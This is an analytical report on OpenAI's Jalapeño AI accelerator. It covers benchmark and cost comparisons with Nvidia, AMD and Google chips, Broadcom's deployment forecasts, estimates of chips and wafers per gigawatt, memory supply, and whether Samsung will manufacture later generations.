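The other check uses MLPerf, a long-running industry benchmark. Nvidia lists 1,183,327 tokens a second for 72 Rubins on DeepSeek R1 and 2,705,130 for 288 GB300s, or about 16,400 per Rubin and 9,400 per GB300. Rubin's rated power is 1,800 to 2,300 watts, depending on the setting, so it produced only 1.1 to 1.4 times as many tokens per rated watt as the GB300. On that basis, Jalapeño would be ahead of Rubin. Combining ratios from different benchmarks is crude, and the two checks disagree, so the ranking for bulk work is still uncertain.

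### Long agent sessions

OpenAI says it designed Jalapeño especially for interactive agents, but an 8k/1k request is very different from an agent session. An agent working on a program may read files, run tests and call other agents for hours, and each step adds to the text the model must process. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) say in *AgentX* that agent work now dominates the traffic of companies that serve models. Their benchmark, also called AgentX, replays recorded sessions with contexts of more than a million tokens.

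Usually, more than 95% of the text at each step is carried over from earlier steps, so the system can reuse the KV cache for that text. If an agent has a context of 200,000 tokens, the chip may have to process fewer than 10,000 new ones. The difficulty is in storing the cache for the other 190,000, finding it again and sending the request to the chips that hold it. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* lists several such sources of overhead, including moving cache to the host processors' memory and back, and notes that none of them show up in a single 8k/1k request.

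Shan and colleagues had seen no AgentX results for Jalapeño, and they warn that systems that do well on 8k/1k may do worse on AgentX. A system's lead can also grow. Rubin's lead over the GB300 was about two to five times on single requests, but up to 30 times per megawatt when Nvidia ran AgentX on a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed Nvidia's figure, which is a maximum and may come from another extreme operating point, but nobody could have predicted it from the 8k/1k results.

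Jalapeño may be able to handle long sessions well. It has about 50% more memory per watt of rated power than the GB300, which leaves more room for caches in a data center with limited power, and it reads that memory quickly. However, the software that manages caches and routes requests does much of the work in a long session. OpenAI has plenty of experience with such software on Nvidia's chips, but its software for Jalapeño was a few months old.

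### Older models

The three test models were not the newest available. Ibarra and colleagues had already criticized CoreWeave for using DeepSeek R1, which they describe as no longer widely used. By August, Nvidia and AMD had results on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.5. Larger and newer models are generally harder to get running on a new chip.

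Using old models does not clearly favor Jalapeño, though. Engineers had spent a long time tuning Nvidia's software for DeepSeek R1, while OpenAI's team had spent weeks, so Nvidia would lose some of its head start on a brand-new model. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* describes the same effect among Nvidia's own chips. Nvidia's older Hopper chips ran DeepSeek R1 well for years because engineers kept improving the code, but they do poorly on Kimi K3, partly because nobody has written the code they need.

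OpenAI says Jalapeño's advantage was larger on the company's own frontier models, but it gave no figures. In a demonstration, SemiAnalysis saw the chip run one of these models, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, at 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 830 tokens a second. Without a result for the same model on Nvidia's hardware, the demonstration shows only that Jalapeño can run OpenAI's models quickly.

### Cost per token

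A chip that saves power can still be expensive to use if it costs too much to buy. According to TechSpot, Broadcom's Hock Tan has said the chip could improve measures such as cost per token by roughly 50% over standard GPUs. Broadcom sells the chip, and neither it nor OpenAI has published the price.

Shan and colleagues estimated total cost of ownership, which is the price of the hardware plus the cost of electricity and the data center. They concluded that Jalapeño and Rubin produce almost the same number of output tokens per dollar. Jalapeño did this without speculative decoding, which they say usually cuts the cost per token to between a third and a fifth of what it would otherwise be. So they expect Jalapeño to become cheaper than Rubin once OpenAI adds speculative decoding. The saving would probably be smaller for bulk work, where the GB300 seems to have gained little from it.

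Ibarra and colleagues estimate that an operator pays $2.36 an hour to own and run a Blackwell GB300, compared with $3.57 for a Rubin and $1.84 for a GB200. Since one Jalapeño has 0.83 times the GB300's peak throughput on DeepSeek R1, it produces cheaper tokens than the GB300 if it costs less than $1.97 an hour. On Kimi K2.5, the limit is $1.81. To halve the cost per token, as in Tan's claim, Jalapeño would have to cost no more than about $0.91 to $0.98 an hour, depending on the model.

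Those limits apply only at peak throughput. When answers must be fast, one Jalapeño can do the work of several GB300s, so it could cost more per hour than a GB300 and still be the cheaper choice. OpenAI's savings therefore depend on how much of its traffic needs fast answers. They also depend on how many chips it makes, because SemiAnalysis's estimate spreads the development cost over chips that OpenAI has not yet made.

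### Tests since August

As of early December 2026, OpenAI and SemiAnalysis do not seem to have published a second round of Jalapeño results, on AgentX or anything else. Meanwhile, in September, SemiAnalysis tested Google's seventh-generation TPU on single requests to the model Qwen 3.5 and found up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. It added the TPU to AgentX in November, according to *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026).

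Hart (2026) reports in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* that AMD's MI455X, which also uses HBM4, reached 21,333 tokens a second per chip on DeepSeek R1 in November's MLPerf results. That is about 30% more than Rubin. AMD also claims up to 30% more tokens per dollar. Shan and colleagues had no MI455X results to include when they wrote in August that Jalapeño had beaten every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test.

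## Production schedule and the number of chips a gigawatt needs

It would take about 800,000 Jalapeño chips to use one gigawatt of data-center power. TSMC will probably not make most of the first large batch until late 2027. OpenAI still planned to have a limited number of systems running by the end of 2026, but in early December there seemed to be no public report that it had started running them.

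### From tape-out to the first chips

The November 2025 tape-out covered the whole CoWoS package, not just the compute die, according to Shan and colleagues. They write that by 25 August OpenAI had spent only three months testing actual silicon, so the first packaged chips probably arrived in late May. This fits what Broadcom's Hock Tan told investors on 3 June, that "we have delivered silicon" and that production was on track for late 2026, according to AllMind AI's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*. OpenAI therefore waited about six months after tape-out for a chip it could test, compared with the usual two to three months. Packaging probably accounts for some of the difference.

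The B0 revision was in the factory by August. Shan and colleagues put its performance per watt roughly 25% above that of A0, the version OpenAI tested. If the benchmark showed the full gain, Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell at peak throughput would grow from 1.5–1.9 times to about 1.9–2.4 times. But Shan and colleagues do not explain where the 25% comes from, and nobody seems to have published tests of B0.

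B0 also lets engineers trace the chip's activity in more detail. Shan and colleagues think this improvement came from experience with A0. If they are right, the design team finished B0 between June and August. At A0's pace, packaged B0 chips would arrive between December 2026 and February 2027. OpenAI might get them sooner because the package design already exists, but it would still have to qualify the chips. The first systems in a data center may therefore contain A0 chips or a few early B0s.

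Those systems will probably be partly a trial. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is working with "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing, and will gather reliability data with its data-center partners through January. OpenAI's next goal after the first production use is 100 megawatts, but they give no date for it.

### Has deployment begun?

Broadcom's next call with investors, on 2 September, made the chip sound further along than it probably was. Tan said that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño in the quarter that ended in early August and would keep shipping it in the next, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call. However, Tan spoke of "production shipments" for Google's newest TPU and Meta's accelerator, and said only that Broadcom had "shipped" Jalapeño. A week earlier, Shan and colleagues had written that it would be some time before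 OpenAI had anything beyond engineering samples, so Broadcom was probably counting samples as shipments.

The most recent evidence comes from the December report about SB Energy's data center. One person familiar with the talks said large-scale shipments would not begin until the end of 2027, according to 新浪财经. The site would be the first to use OpenAI's chips on a large scale, according to Faisal. A small deployment could have started without an announcement, but a large one had probably not started. Broadcom plans to report its next results on 9 December.

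| Date | Milestone | Source | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues | Done |
| June 2026 | Samples running AI models in the lab | OpenAI | Done |
| May to early August 2026 | First shipments from Broadcom | StatementDog | Done, but probably samples |
| August 2026 | B0 in manufacture | Shan and colleagues | No published results |
| End of 2026 | Limited number of systems in use | Axios | No public report of a start |
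| 2027 | Gradual ramp, with most output at the end of the year | Shan and colleagues | Estimate |
| 2027 | 1.3 gigawatts deployed | StatementDog | Broadcom's forecast |
| 2028 | Over 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor deployed | StatementDog | Broadcom's forecast |
| End of 2029 | 10 gigawatts deployed | OpenAI and Broadcom's 2025 announcement | Target |

### What Broadcom has told investors

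Broadcom has given investors more precise volumes than OpenAI has given the public. In March 2026, Tan said OpenAI would deploy more than one gigawatt in 2027, according to Stocktwits' *Broadcom Shares Climb*. In June he put the figure at 1.3 gigawatts and called it a "contractual commitment" within the larger agreement for 10 gigawatts by 2029. OpenAI left the 10-gigawatt total out of its announcement that month, so Tan's remark is evidence that the companies had not dropped it.

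The phrase "contractual commitment" suggests that at least the first phase is more than a goal. But Tan did not say whether OpenAI had to buy the chips, Broadcom had to deliver them, or both. He also did not say what would happen if either company failed to do so. In September, Tan repeated the 1.3-gigawatt figure but called it a "planned deployment".

For 2028, Tan said Broadcom had "line of sight" to more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and Gen 2 together, which would make OpenAI its second-largest customer for custom accelerators, after Anthropic. If those 5 gigawatts are on top of the 1.3, OpenAI would have about 6.3 by the end of 2028 and would need another 3.7 in 2029 to reach its target. That would mean roughly quadrupling its deployments from 2027 to 2028, with a chip that had not taped out when Tan spoke.

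"Line of sight" is also weaker than a sales forecast. On the September call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein added up the plans Tan had described for all of Broadcom's customers and got about 30 gigawatts for 2027 and 2028. Broadcom expected AI revenue of $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, so Rasgon calculated that it would earn only $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. But later in the call, Tan put Broadcom's revenue at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, the two-year total of $345 billion covers 11.5 to 17 gigawatts, or roughly 40–60% of the plans.

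Tan said Broadcom had assumed "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts because some data centers would not be ready in time. The gap looks bigger than that. Anthropic plans to deploy 5 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027. At Tan's lowest price, those and OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would bring Broadcom at least $126 billion, more than it expects from all its AI customers that year. Either the forecast is deliberately low, or some of those gigawatts will cost less or arrive later than Tan's figures imply.

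A lower price and a later arrival are both plausible for OpenAI. The internal memo reported in May implies a price of about $14 billion per gigawatt for the first phase. If most Jalapeños leave the factory at the end of 2027, many will come after Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November.

Even if 2027 means the calendar year, OpenAI would struggle to have 1.3 gigawatts, or about a million chips, running by that December. If half of the chips arrived in the last quarter, Celestica and the data-center operators would have to build and install more than 300 pairs of racks a week, and the racks finished in December would be unlikely to be in service before 2028. Broadcom could therefore meet its shipment forecast while OpenAI had well under 1.3 gigawatts in use.

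### Whose dates to believe

OpenAI has reasons to announce an early start. A working chip helps it bargain with Nvidia and its other suppliers and persuade lenders to finance more chips. OpenAI has also promised very little for 2026. Richard Ho told Axios that OpenAI needs so many of the chips that it can't imagine when it could sell any to others, which is good evidence of demand but not of supply.

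Broadcom wants its shareholders to expect growth, and a forecast of 5 gigawatts for one customer makes the future look better than the current quarter. Its stock had risen only 6% in 2026 by the day of the September call, against 12% for the S&P 500, and fell almost 2% after the results, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026). But a listed company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors, and missing a revenue forecast usually hurts its share price. Tan told analysts that Broadcom tries to be conservative. That caution applies more to the revenue figures than to the gigawatts, which Tan presented as customers' plans.

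SemiAnalysis sells estimates of chip production, so it has a commercial reason to be accurate. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which let SemiAnalysis staff into the lab, and its August article is enthusiastic about the chip. That makes its prediction of a late ramp, one of the article's less flattering claims, more believable. Only subscribers can see its figures for unit volumes and prices.

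The dates conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI can start with a few racks in December 2026 and Broadcom can ship about a gigawatt of chips during 2027, even if most of them come late in the year. SemiAnalysis and the anonymous source in December both point to a late ramp, although they might have heard it from the same people.

### How many chips are in a gigawatt

A pair of Jalapeño racks draws about 160 kilowatts for 128 chips, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so it can run 800,000 chips in 6,250 pairs of racks. At the same rate, 100 megawatts can run 80,000 chips and 10 gigawatts can run 8 million.

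These figures are upper limits because they leave out the power used for cooling and lost elsewhere in the building. If a data center used 1.2 watts in total for each watt that reached the racks, a gigawatt from the grid would run about 667,000 chips. OpenAI and Broadcom have not said whether their gigawatt figures cover only the racks or the whole building.

Operators also have to reserve more power than the racks normally draw. If they reserve the full 180 kilowatts for each pair of racks, a gigawatt can power 711,000 chips, or about 593,000 after the building's losses. The realistic range is therefore about 600,000 to 800,000 chips per gigawatt.

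The chip count gives a rough price per chip. Tan's $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, divided among 800,000 chips, comes to $25,000 to $37,500 each, including Broadcom's networking. The $18 billion in the May memo comes to about $17,000 for each of the first phase's 1.04 million chips. Tan was describing Broadcom's customers in general, and the memo may have left out networking, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

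The estimate of 8 million chips for 10 gigawatts is the least realistic number here, because OpenAI will not fill all that capacity with Jalapeños. Tan expects each generation of chip to draw more power, which means fewer chips per gigawatt. If Gen 2 and Gen 3 systems drew twice as much power per chip as Jalapeño and used 8 of the 10 gigawatts, OpenAI would need 4.8 million chips in total.

### From chips to wafers

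TSMC prints chips on round silicon wafers 300 millimeters across. Jalapeño's compute die is close to the largest size a chipmaking machine can print, which is 26 by 33 millimeters, or about 8.6 square centimeters. A wafer has the area of 82 dies that size, but only about 60 whole ones fit because the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round.

Some of those dies will have defects. In the simplest model, defects fall at random, and the share of dies with none is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 42% of the dies would have no defects. OpenAI can use more than 42%, because Jalapeño works with some faulty cores or memory channels switched off.

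Nobody has published Jalapeño's yield, so the table below uses two assumed values for illustration. A wafer provides 48 usable chips at an 80% yield and 30 at a 50% yield. The last column assumes six memory stacks per chip, the number Jalapeño's capacity and bandwidth suggest.

| Power at the racks | Pairs of racks | Chips | Wafers at 80% yield | Wafers at 50% yield | HBM4 stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
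| 100 megawatts | 625 | 80,000 | 1,700 | 2,700 | 480,000 |
| 1 gigawatt | 6,250 | 800,000 | 16,700 | 26,700 | 4.8 million |
| 1.3 gigawatts | 8,125 | 1.04 million | 21,700 | 34,700 | 6.2 million |
| 10 gigawatts | 62,500 | 8 million | 167,000 | 267,000 | 48 million |

Chips for 1.3 gigawatts would take about 1,800 to 2,900 wafers a month if production were spread evenly over a year. The late ramp makes the peak higher. If half the chips had to be ready in one quarter, TSMC would have to start 3,600 to 5,800 wafers a month several months before that quarter.

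The table covers only the compute die. Each package also contains a smaller chip for its network connections, which Shan and colleagues say is made on N3E, another of TSMC's 3-nanometer processes. Spares and replacements for failed chips would also add to the total.

### What limits output

When asked in September which shortage mattered most, Tan said it was a "multidimensional problem" and different parts could become the bottleneck at different times. Tan named leading-edge wafers, substrates, memory, and "land, power and shell", meaning the site, its electricity and the building.

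None of these seems to be holding Jalapeño back in late 2026. The 100 megawatts that OpenAI wants next would need fewer than 3,000 wafers even at the lower yield. In August, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and preparing to operate it at scale, and a revision was in the factory. More wafers would not have helped much until that work was finished.

Wafers matter more for 2027 and 2028. Broadcom says it has secured enough supply to meet its revenue forecasts for both years. It also says that demand exceeds the 2027 forecast and that it will try to get more supply. Because Broadcom buys a lot of TSMC's advanced capacity, this is indirect evidence that the capacity is tight. Tan did not say how many wafers Broadcom has secured, and neither company appears to have disclosed how much capacity TSMC has set aside for Jalapeño. OpenAI also has to share Broadcom's supply with bigger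 customers. Anthropic's planned 5 gigawatts for 2027 are almost four times OpenAI's 1.3, and Google has its own orders. OpenAI could therefore struggle to get extra chips at short notice even if it had the money and power for them.

Advanced packaging may be a tighter limit than printing the dies. The compute die and its memory stacks sit on a shared base, which TSMC also makes in wafer form. If that base is a little over twice the area of the compute die, only about 20 fit on a wafer. A gigawatt would then need about 40,000 packaging wafers, compared with 17,000 to 27,000 for the compute dies. The size of Jalapeño's base is a guess, but any base that holds a full-sized die and six memory stacks will require more packaging wafers than compute wafers.

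The finished assembly then goes on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the system. Broadcom is building its own substrate factory in Singapore and expects to start using it in fiscal 2027. Tan said the factory would address a "key part" of the company's supply bottlenecks. Broadcom probably wouldn't build one if it could easily buy enough substrates, so the project is stronger evidence of a shortage than a general complaint about supply.

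A gigawatt of Jalapeños needs two scarce kinds of memory. The chips need about 173 million gigabytes of HBM4, which Nvidia and AMD also want, and their host processors need ordinary memory. Shan and colleagues list 1.5 terabytes for each host, or 150 million gigabytes for the 100,000 hosts in a gigawatt. Broadcom does not necessarily supply the host memory, so OpenAI or its partners may have to find it. Without it, even finished racks of accelerators could not be put to use. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Tan said the memory shortage could delay customers from deploying Broadcom's products.

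Tan stressed data centers more than any other limit. Sites and power take a long time to prepare, and Tan said they determine when the capacity becomes available. Broadcom is unsure whether customers can install its chips on time, even after it has shipped them. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, said on the call that OpenAI and Anthropic often depend on cloud companies for buildings and power, and that those companies may prefer a different chip. Tan conceded that the two labs use other companies' clouds for now, but expected them to run their own data centers in the long term.

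OpenAI seems at risk of not having enough space and power for its chips in 2027. The SB Energy building it was still negotiating for in December 2026 would hold less than a quarter of the 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027, though OpenAI could also use other sites or buildings it already has. If most of the chips arrive at the end of 2027, it has only about a year to get the rest of the space and power ready.

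## The next-generation chip and the September 2026 statement about Samsung

OpenAI has confirmed that it is developing two successors to Jalapeño, but it has not confirmed who will manufacture them. Harrison Kim's 9 September remark seems to be the only public statement by an OpenAI manager that links Samsung to their production. Samsung agreed in July to make future chips for Broadcom, so it could plausibly make a later OpenAI accelerator. But Kim may have been talking about memory, and by early December neither OpenAI nor Samsung appeared to have announced a manufacturing contract.

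### What is known about Gen 2 and Gen 3

In August, OpenAI described Gen 2 as "deep in development" and Gen 3 as "taking shape". It promised only that each generation would build on the last and improve efficiency and speed. It did not disclose either chip's process node, foundry, tape-out date or planned volume. It also did not say whether the chips are for inference, training or both, though it expects to keep using Nvidia's accelerators for training.

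Broadcom expects to deploy Gen 2 in 2028, and the chip had not taped out by early September 2026. If OpenAI keeps to its plan, Jalapeño will have taken about 13 months to go from tape-out to its first limited use. At roughly the same pace, Gen 2 would have to tape out by about the end of 2026 to enter service in early 2028, or by the middle of 2027 to enter service in summer 2028.

OpenAI has probably already chosen a foundry for Gen 2, because its engineers would have needed the foundry's design kit well before the end of 2026 to meet the earlier date. The old reports that the second chip would use TSMC's A16 process are too weak to establish which foundry it chose.

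Jalapeño went from concept to its planned first use in about two years, so Gen 3, which was only taking shape in August 2026, would probably not be ready before late 2028. OpenAI could still have been choosing a foundry for it when Kim spoke.

### What Harrison Kim said

Kim was speaking at a hotel in Seoul on the first anniversary of OpenAI's Korean office. According to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, Kim named "joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing" as one of the areas of most progress with Samsung, but did not elaborate. Samsung replied that it could not confirm information related to customers. That reply doesn't clarify what Samsung would supply, because OpenAI would be a customer whether it bought finished processors or memory.

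A Korean news site published a long Q&A from the event, 안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려" [일문일답]*, but none of it concerns Samsung's role in making chips. When asked about the Korean chip industry, Kim said OpenAI was working hard to secure supplies for its future infrastructure, so cooperation with Korean companies in the semiconductor supply chain was very important. That answer could cover memory, manufacturing or both.

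The remark about joint production may therefore have come from Kim's prepared presentation. If so, OpenAI's headquarters is more likely to have checked it than if Kim had been answering an unexpected question. Kim was also careful when a reporter asked about Stargate Korea, a plan to build data centers with Samsung and SK. Kim said it was taking longer than expected and that it was too early to announce more.

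On the other hand, Kim had reason to praise Samsung because it is one of the largest corporate users of ChatGPT. The English wording may also be a translation, which would make small differences weak evidence, such as whether "we" means OpenAI alone or OpenAI and Samsung together.

Some news coverage went further than Kim did. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* had a cautious title, but its first sentence described Kim as having revealed a plan to use Samsung's foundry. The article then acknowledged that OpenAI had not explained which processor it meant. Shaik (2026) presented the deal as certain in the headline *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI*. Kim did not mention a foundry contract, and "joint production" is not a standard term for one.

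### What has happened since

The day after the press conference, a Korean news agency reported that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, would give the keynote at Samsung's AI Forum on 30 September. *오픈AI 'AI칩 브레인' 삼성 온다…30일 삼성 AI포럼 기조연설* (서, 2026) described the two companies as expanding their cooperation to joint research and production of next-generation AI chips, and to memory supply. Listing memory separately suggests that the reporter understood Kim to mean something other than memory, but this was the reporter's interpretation, not new information from either company.

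Sam Altman visited Korea with Ho on 30 and 31 October, according to 박 (2026) in *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화*. Samsung presented its meeting with Altman as a seminar on using AI in business. The Korea Times' *Samsung execs meet Open AI's Sam Altman to discuss AI transformation* (2026) reports that about 50 executives attended, including some from Samsung's finance and biotechnology companies. Samsung's chip chief also attended, but neither company announced a new memory deal, as TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* notes.

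Ho's presence suggests the visit was about more than selling ChatGPT, but it does not show what Samsung might make, because a head of hardware has to secure both memory and processors.

### Samsung as a second source for Jalapeño

Samsung may make Jalapeño alongside TSMC. Tom's Hardware took the use of both foundries as a hint that OpenAI needs huge volumes. It does, since Broadcom's plan for 2027 alone would require about a million Jalapeño chips.

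The timing is bad, however, because OpenAI would be paying for a second version of a chip it was about to replace. Even if engineers had begun adapting Jalapeño for Samsung in July 2026 and finished in six months, which would be fast, the Samsung version would enter limited use in about February 2028 at Jalapeño's pace. Broadcom expects to start deploying Gen 2 that same year.

The work would also be harder than moving between two similar processes. Jalapeño's TSMC process uses FinFET transistors, in which the gate that switches the current covers three sides of a raised fin. Samsung's 3- and 2-nanometer processes use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel.

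Kim's wording does not fit well either, because Kim spoke of chips that "we are developing", while OpenAI had already unveiled Jalapeño and a revised version was in the factory. This is the least likely of the possibilities. A report that Samsung had received its own tape-out of Jalapeño would be good evidence for it, as a similar report was for Tesla's AI5.

### Samsung as the foundry for Gen 2 or Gen 3

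The most natural reading of "production" and "next-generation chips" is a foundry role for Samsung in a later generation. An earlier meeting also supports this reading. On 25 July, six weeks before Kim spoke, Altman met Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The agenda included high-bandwidth memory, ordinary DRAM and advanced foundry services, according to *이재용-올트먼, 오픈AI 본사서 회동···AI 인프라 협력 논의* (유, 2026).

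The same day, a news site reported that Samsung and Broadcom had agreed on a strategic partnership in memory and foundry services worth 290 trillion won, or about $200 billion. The companies plan to use Samsung's packaging technology and its processes of 2 nanometers and below for Broadcom's next-generation chips.

OpenAI's designs reach the foundry through Broadcom, so if Broadcom is already preparing chips for Samsung's processes, OpenAI could use Samsung without finding a new implementation partner. OpenAI might then describe the work as a joint project with Samsung even if Broadcom signed the contract.

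But OpenAI does not appear in the reported terms. Broadcom also makes accelerators for Google, Meta and others, and its own networking chips, and any of these chips could be the first to move to Samsung. It is also unclear how much of the $200 billion is for memory and how much is binding.

Gen 2's schedule is another reason to doubt that Samsung will make it. If the chip is due to tape out around the end of 2026, its engineers probably chose a process before Broadcom and Samsung signed their agreement in July. They could still have chosen Samsung, because companies often do months of engineering work before signing a large deal, and Kim's mention of "progress" would fit such early work. But a Samsung-made Gen 3 requires fewer assumptions, since OpenAI had time to choose that chip's foundry after July.

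Samsung could also make only a less demanding part of Gen 2, such as a small network chip like the one in Jalapeño's package, while TSMC makes the compute die. This would count as joint production of a next-generation chip but would do little to reduce OpenAI's dependence on TSMC.

The best confirmation would be a statement from OpenAI, Broadcom or Samsung that named the generation and the process. A regulatory filing could also help. In July 2025 Samsung disclosed a $16.5 billion manufacturing contract without naming the customer, and Elon Musk then said it was Tesla. A large order placed directly by OpenAI might become public the same way, but one placed through Broadcom would be harder to spot.

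### A chip for OpenAI's consumer devices

OpenAI is also working on consumer devices. In early September, press reports described a 2-nanometer chip project for these devices with Samsung and Arm, the British company that designs processor cores. The Commercial Times report about "Titan" had already mentioned such a chip for earbuds.

Kim spoke within days of those reports, which makes this reading attractive. A device chip would also suit Samsung, which has long made processors for its own phones. OpenAI would gain from Samsung's experience with low-power chips, and the two companies would have plenty to research together.

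Such a chip could require a large order. A wafer holds about 640 dies of one square centimeter, roughly the size of a phone processor. If 60% of them worked, ten million devices would take about 26,000 wafers, about the same number as a gigawatt of Jalapeños would need at a 50% yield. A chip for earbuds would be much smaller and take fewer wafers. A report of large wafer orders from OpenAI would therefore not prove that Samsung was making an accelerator.

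The main objection is that OpenAI had used "generation" for Jalapeño's successors two weeks before Kim spoke. Reporters at the event would have taken "the next-generation chips we are developing" to mean those successors, and Kim probably knew that. The reports about a device chip also relied on unnamed sources, and even if one were correct, it would not show that Kim was referring to that chip.

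Once the device is on sale, specialists could open it and examine its chips, and this teardown could reveal who made its processor. It would not reveal who manufactures Gen 2 and Gen 3.

### Memory for the accelerators

Samsung may already be the supplier of Jalapeño's HBM4. SemiAnalysis considers this likely, but neither OpenAI nor Samsung appears to have confirmed it. TechSpot's *Samsung is working with OpenAI on next-generation chips* describes Samsung as a potential supplier of advanced AI memory and connects Kim's comments to OpenAI's need for more of it. Kim had told reporters that demand for memory would keep growing.

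The phrase "joint production and research" would fit custom HBM much better than ordinary memory purchases. An HBM stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that controls the memory and passes data to the processor. In custom HBM, the base die includes some of the customer's own circuits. This could free up space on the compute die, which is already full-sized in Jalapeño.

Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies in its own foundry, so a custom version for OpenAI would involve both Samsung's memory and foundry businesses. OpenAI's engineers would have to agree with Samsung on where to put each circuit and then test the processor and memory together. OpenAI has more reason than most companies to care about how the memory works, because Jalapeño pairs each core with its own slice of memory.

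Still, Kim called them chips that "we are developing", which is an odd way to describe memory made by a supplier. The July agenda also listed advanced foundry services separately from HBM. Memory is the most certain part of the relationship, but Kim may not have been referring to it.

An announcement that Samsung was making a custom base die for OpenAI would support the memory reading, but Samsung could also be doing foundry work on the processor. The July agenda suggests that OpenAI wanted to discuss both. Most likely, Kim was loosely describing several projects with Samsung, including early work on manufacturing a later accelerator.

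### The letters of intent for memory

Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent in October 2025 to supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program. The agreements projected demand equal to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, calls this a production target, not a binding order.

The figure of 900,000 wafers a month is far too large to be only for OpenAI's own chips. The Jalapeños in the 1.3-gigawatt first phase need about 6.2 million memory stacks, or about 75 million memory dies if each stack contains 12. At an assumed 300 to 500 usable dies per wafer, that is 150,000 to 250,000 wafers. Samsung and SK Hynix could start that many in about five to eight days at the projected rate. Most of the projected memory must therefore be for other equipment, such as Nvidia's accelerators and ordinary servers, or for much later chips.

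OpenAI's position has weakened since it signed the letters. Jie reports that Samsung has sold out of HBM for 2027. SK Hynix says its output through 2029 is effectively accounted for, though some is still under negotiation. It also says customers want more than twice what it can supply. A letter of intent does not guarantee OpenAI a share of this memory. OpenAI may have since signed firm contracts, directly or through Broadcom, but it has not announced any.

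Memory will also cost more. The research firm TrendForce expects the average selling price of HBM to rise 121% in 2027. If memory made up a third of a chip's cost, that rise would make the chip about 40% more expensive. The increase for Jalapeño should be smaller, because it already uses HBM4, and part of the rise TrendForce expects comes from customers switching to HBM4 from cheaper, older types.

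Because of the shortage, Samsung could attract foundry customers by promising them HBM, which TSMC can't do because it doesn't make memory. Nobody has reported such an offer to OpenAI, but Broadcom's agreement with Samsung combines memory and foundry services. If memory is the main limit on how many chips OpenAI can deploy, the company might accept a somewhat worse manufacturing process to get more memory.

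### What Samsung's foundry can offer

Samsung Foundry needs large customers. In *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry*, Hsiao (2026) says Samsung's two logic-chip businesses are losing money. One is the foundry, and the other is presumably the division that designs Samsung's own processors. But Hsiao also reports that the foundry is running out of capacity.

A foundry can have both problems at once, because it has to pay for a new factory before the factory produces much, and a low yield means it uses many wafers for each batch of good chips. Hsiao's article also treats OpenAI's statement as more important for showing where Samsung's advanced wafers are going than for adding a famous customer. If Samsung is short of advanced capacity, OpenAI cannot assume that Samsung will provide a quick alternative to TSMC.

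Samsung has other customers for that capacity. It uses its 2-nanometer process for its own phone processors, and Tesla has taped out a version of its AI5 chip on the same process. Samsung also plans to make Tesla's AI6 at its new plant in Taylor, Texas. The agreement with Broadcom could add several more large chips. The Texas plant might appeal to OpenAI because many of the data centers it is building are in the United States, but neither OpenAI nor Samsung has linked the plant to an OpenAI chip.

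Yield could be a bigger problem than capacity. Samsung does not publish its yields, and even if its yield for a phone processor were good, the same process might not make a large accelerator economically. If defects fall at random, a die with eight times the area has no defects only if all eight equal parts of it have none. The table shows the share of larger dies that would have no defects, given the share of one-square-centimeter dies without defects on the same process. The starting values are illustrations, not estimates for Samsung.

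| Defect-free share at 1 cm² | At 4.3 cm², half of Jalapeño's compute die | At 8.6 cm², about the size of Jalapeño's compute die |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11% | 1% |
| 80% | 38% | 15% |
| 90% | 64% | 40% |

A process good enough for phones can therefore be very poor for a chip like Jalapeño. OpenAI could reduce the problem by disabling faulty cores, as it does on Jalapeño. But at the lowest yield in the table, each large die would have more than four defects on average, some of which would probably hit circuits with no spare.

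OpenAI could also build Gen 2 or Gen 3 from smaller dies. Each die would be more likely to work, and engineers could test the dies before joining them in a package. But this would bring back the delay between dies that OpenAI avoided in Jalapeño. Choosing Samsung might therefore affect the chip's architecture as well as its layout.

### What a second foundry would cost

OpenAI could have TSMC and Samsung make the same generation, as Tesla is doing with AI5, or alternate generations between them. Alternating would be much cheaper because OpenAI would pay for each chip's physical design only once. A reasonable upper limit for the extra cost of making the same chip at both foundries is the $500 million that Reuters' sources gave for one version of an ambitious chip, since OpenAI could reuse much of the design.

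An extra $500 million spread over the roughly one million chips in OpenAI's first phase comes to about $480 per chip, only about 3% of the $17,000 per chip that the leaked financing memo implies. If Samsung made just 80,000 chips, enough for 100 megawatts, the extra cost would be $6,250 per chip. A second foundry therefore makes financial sense only if it gets a substantial share of the production.

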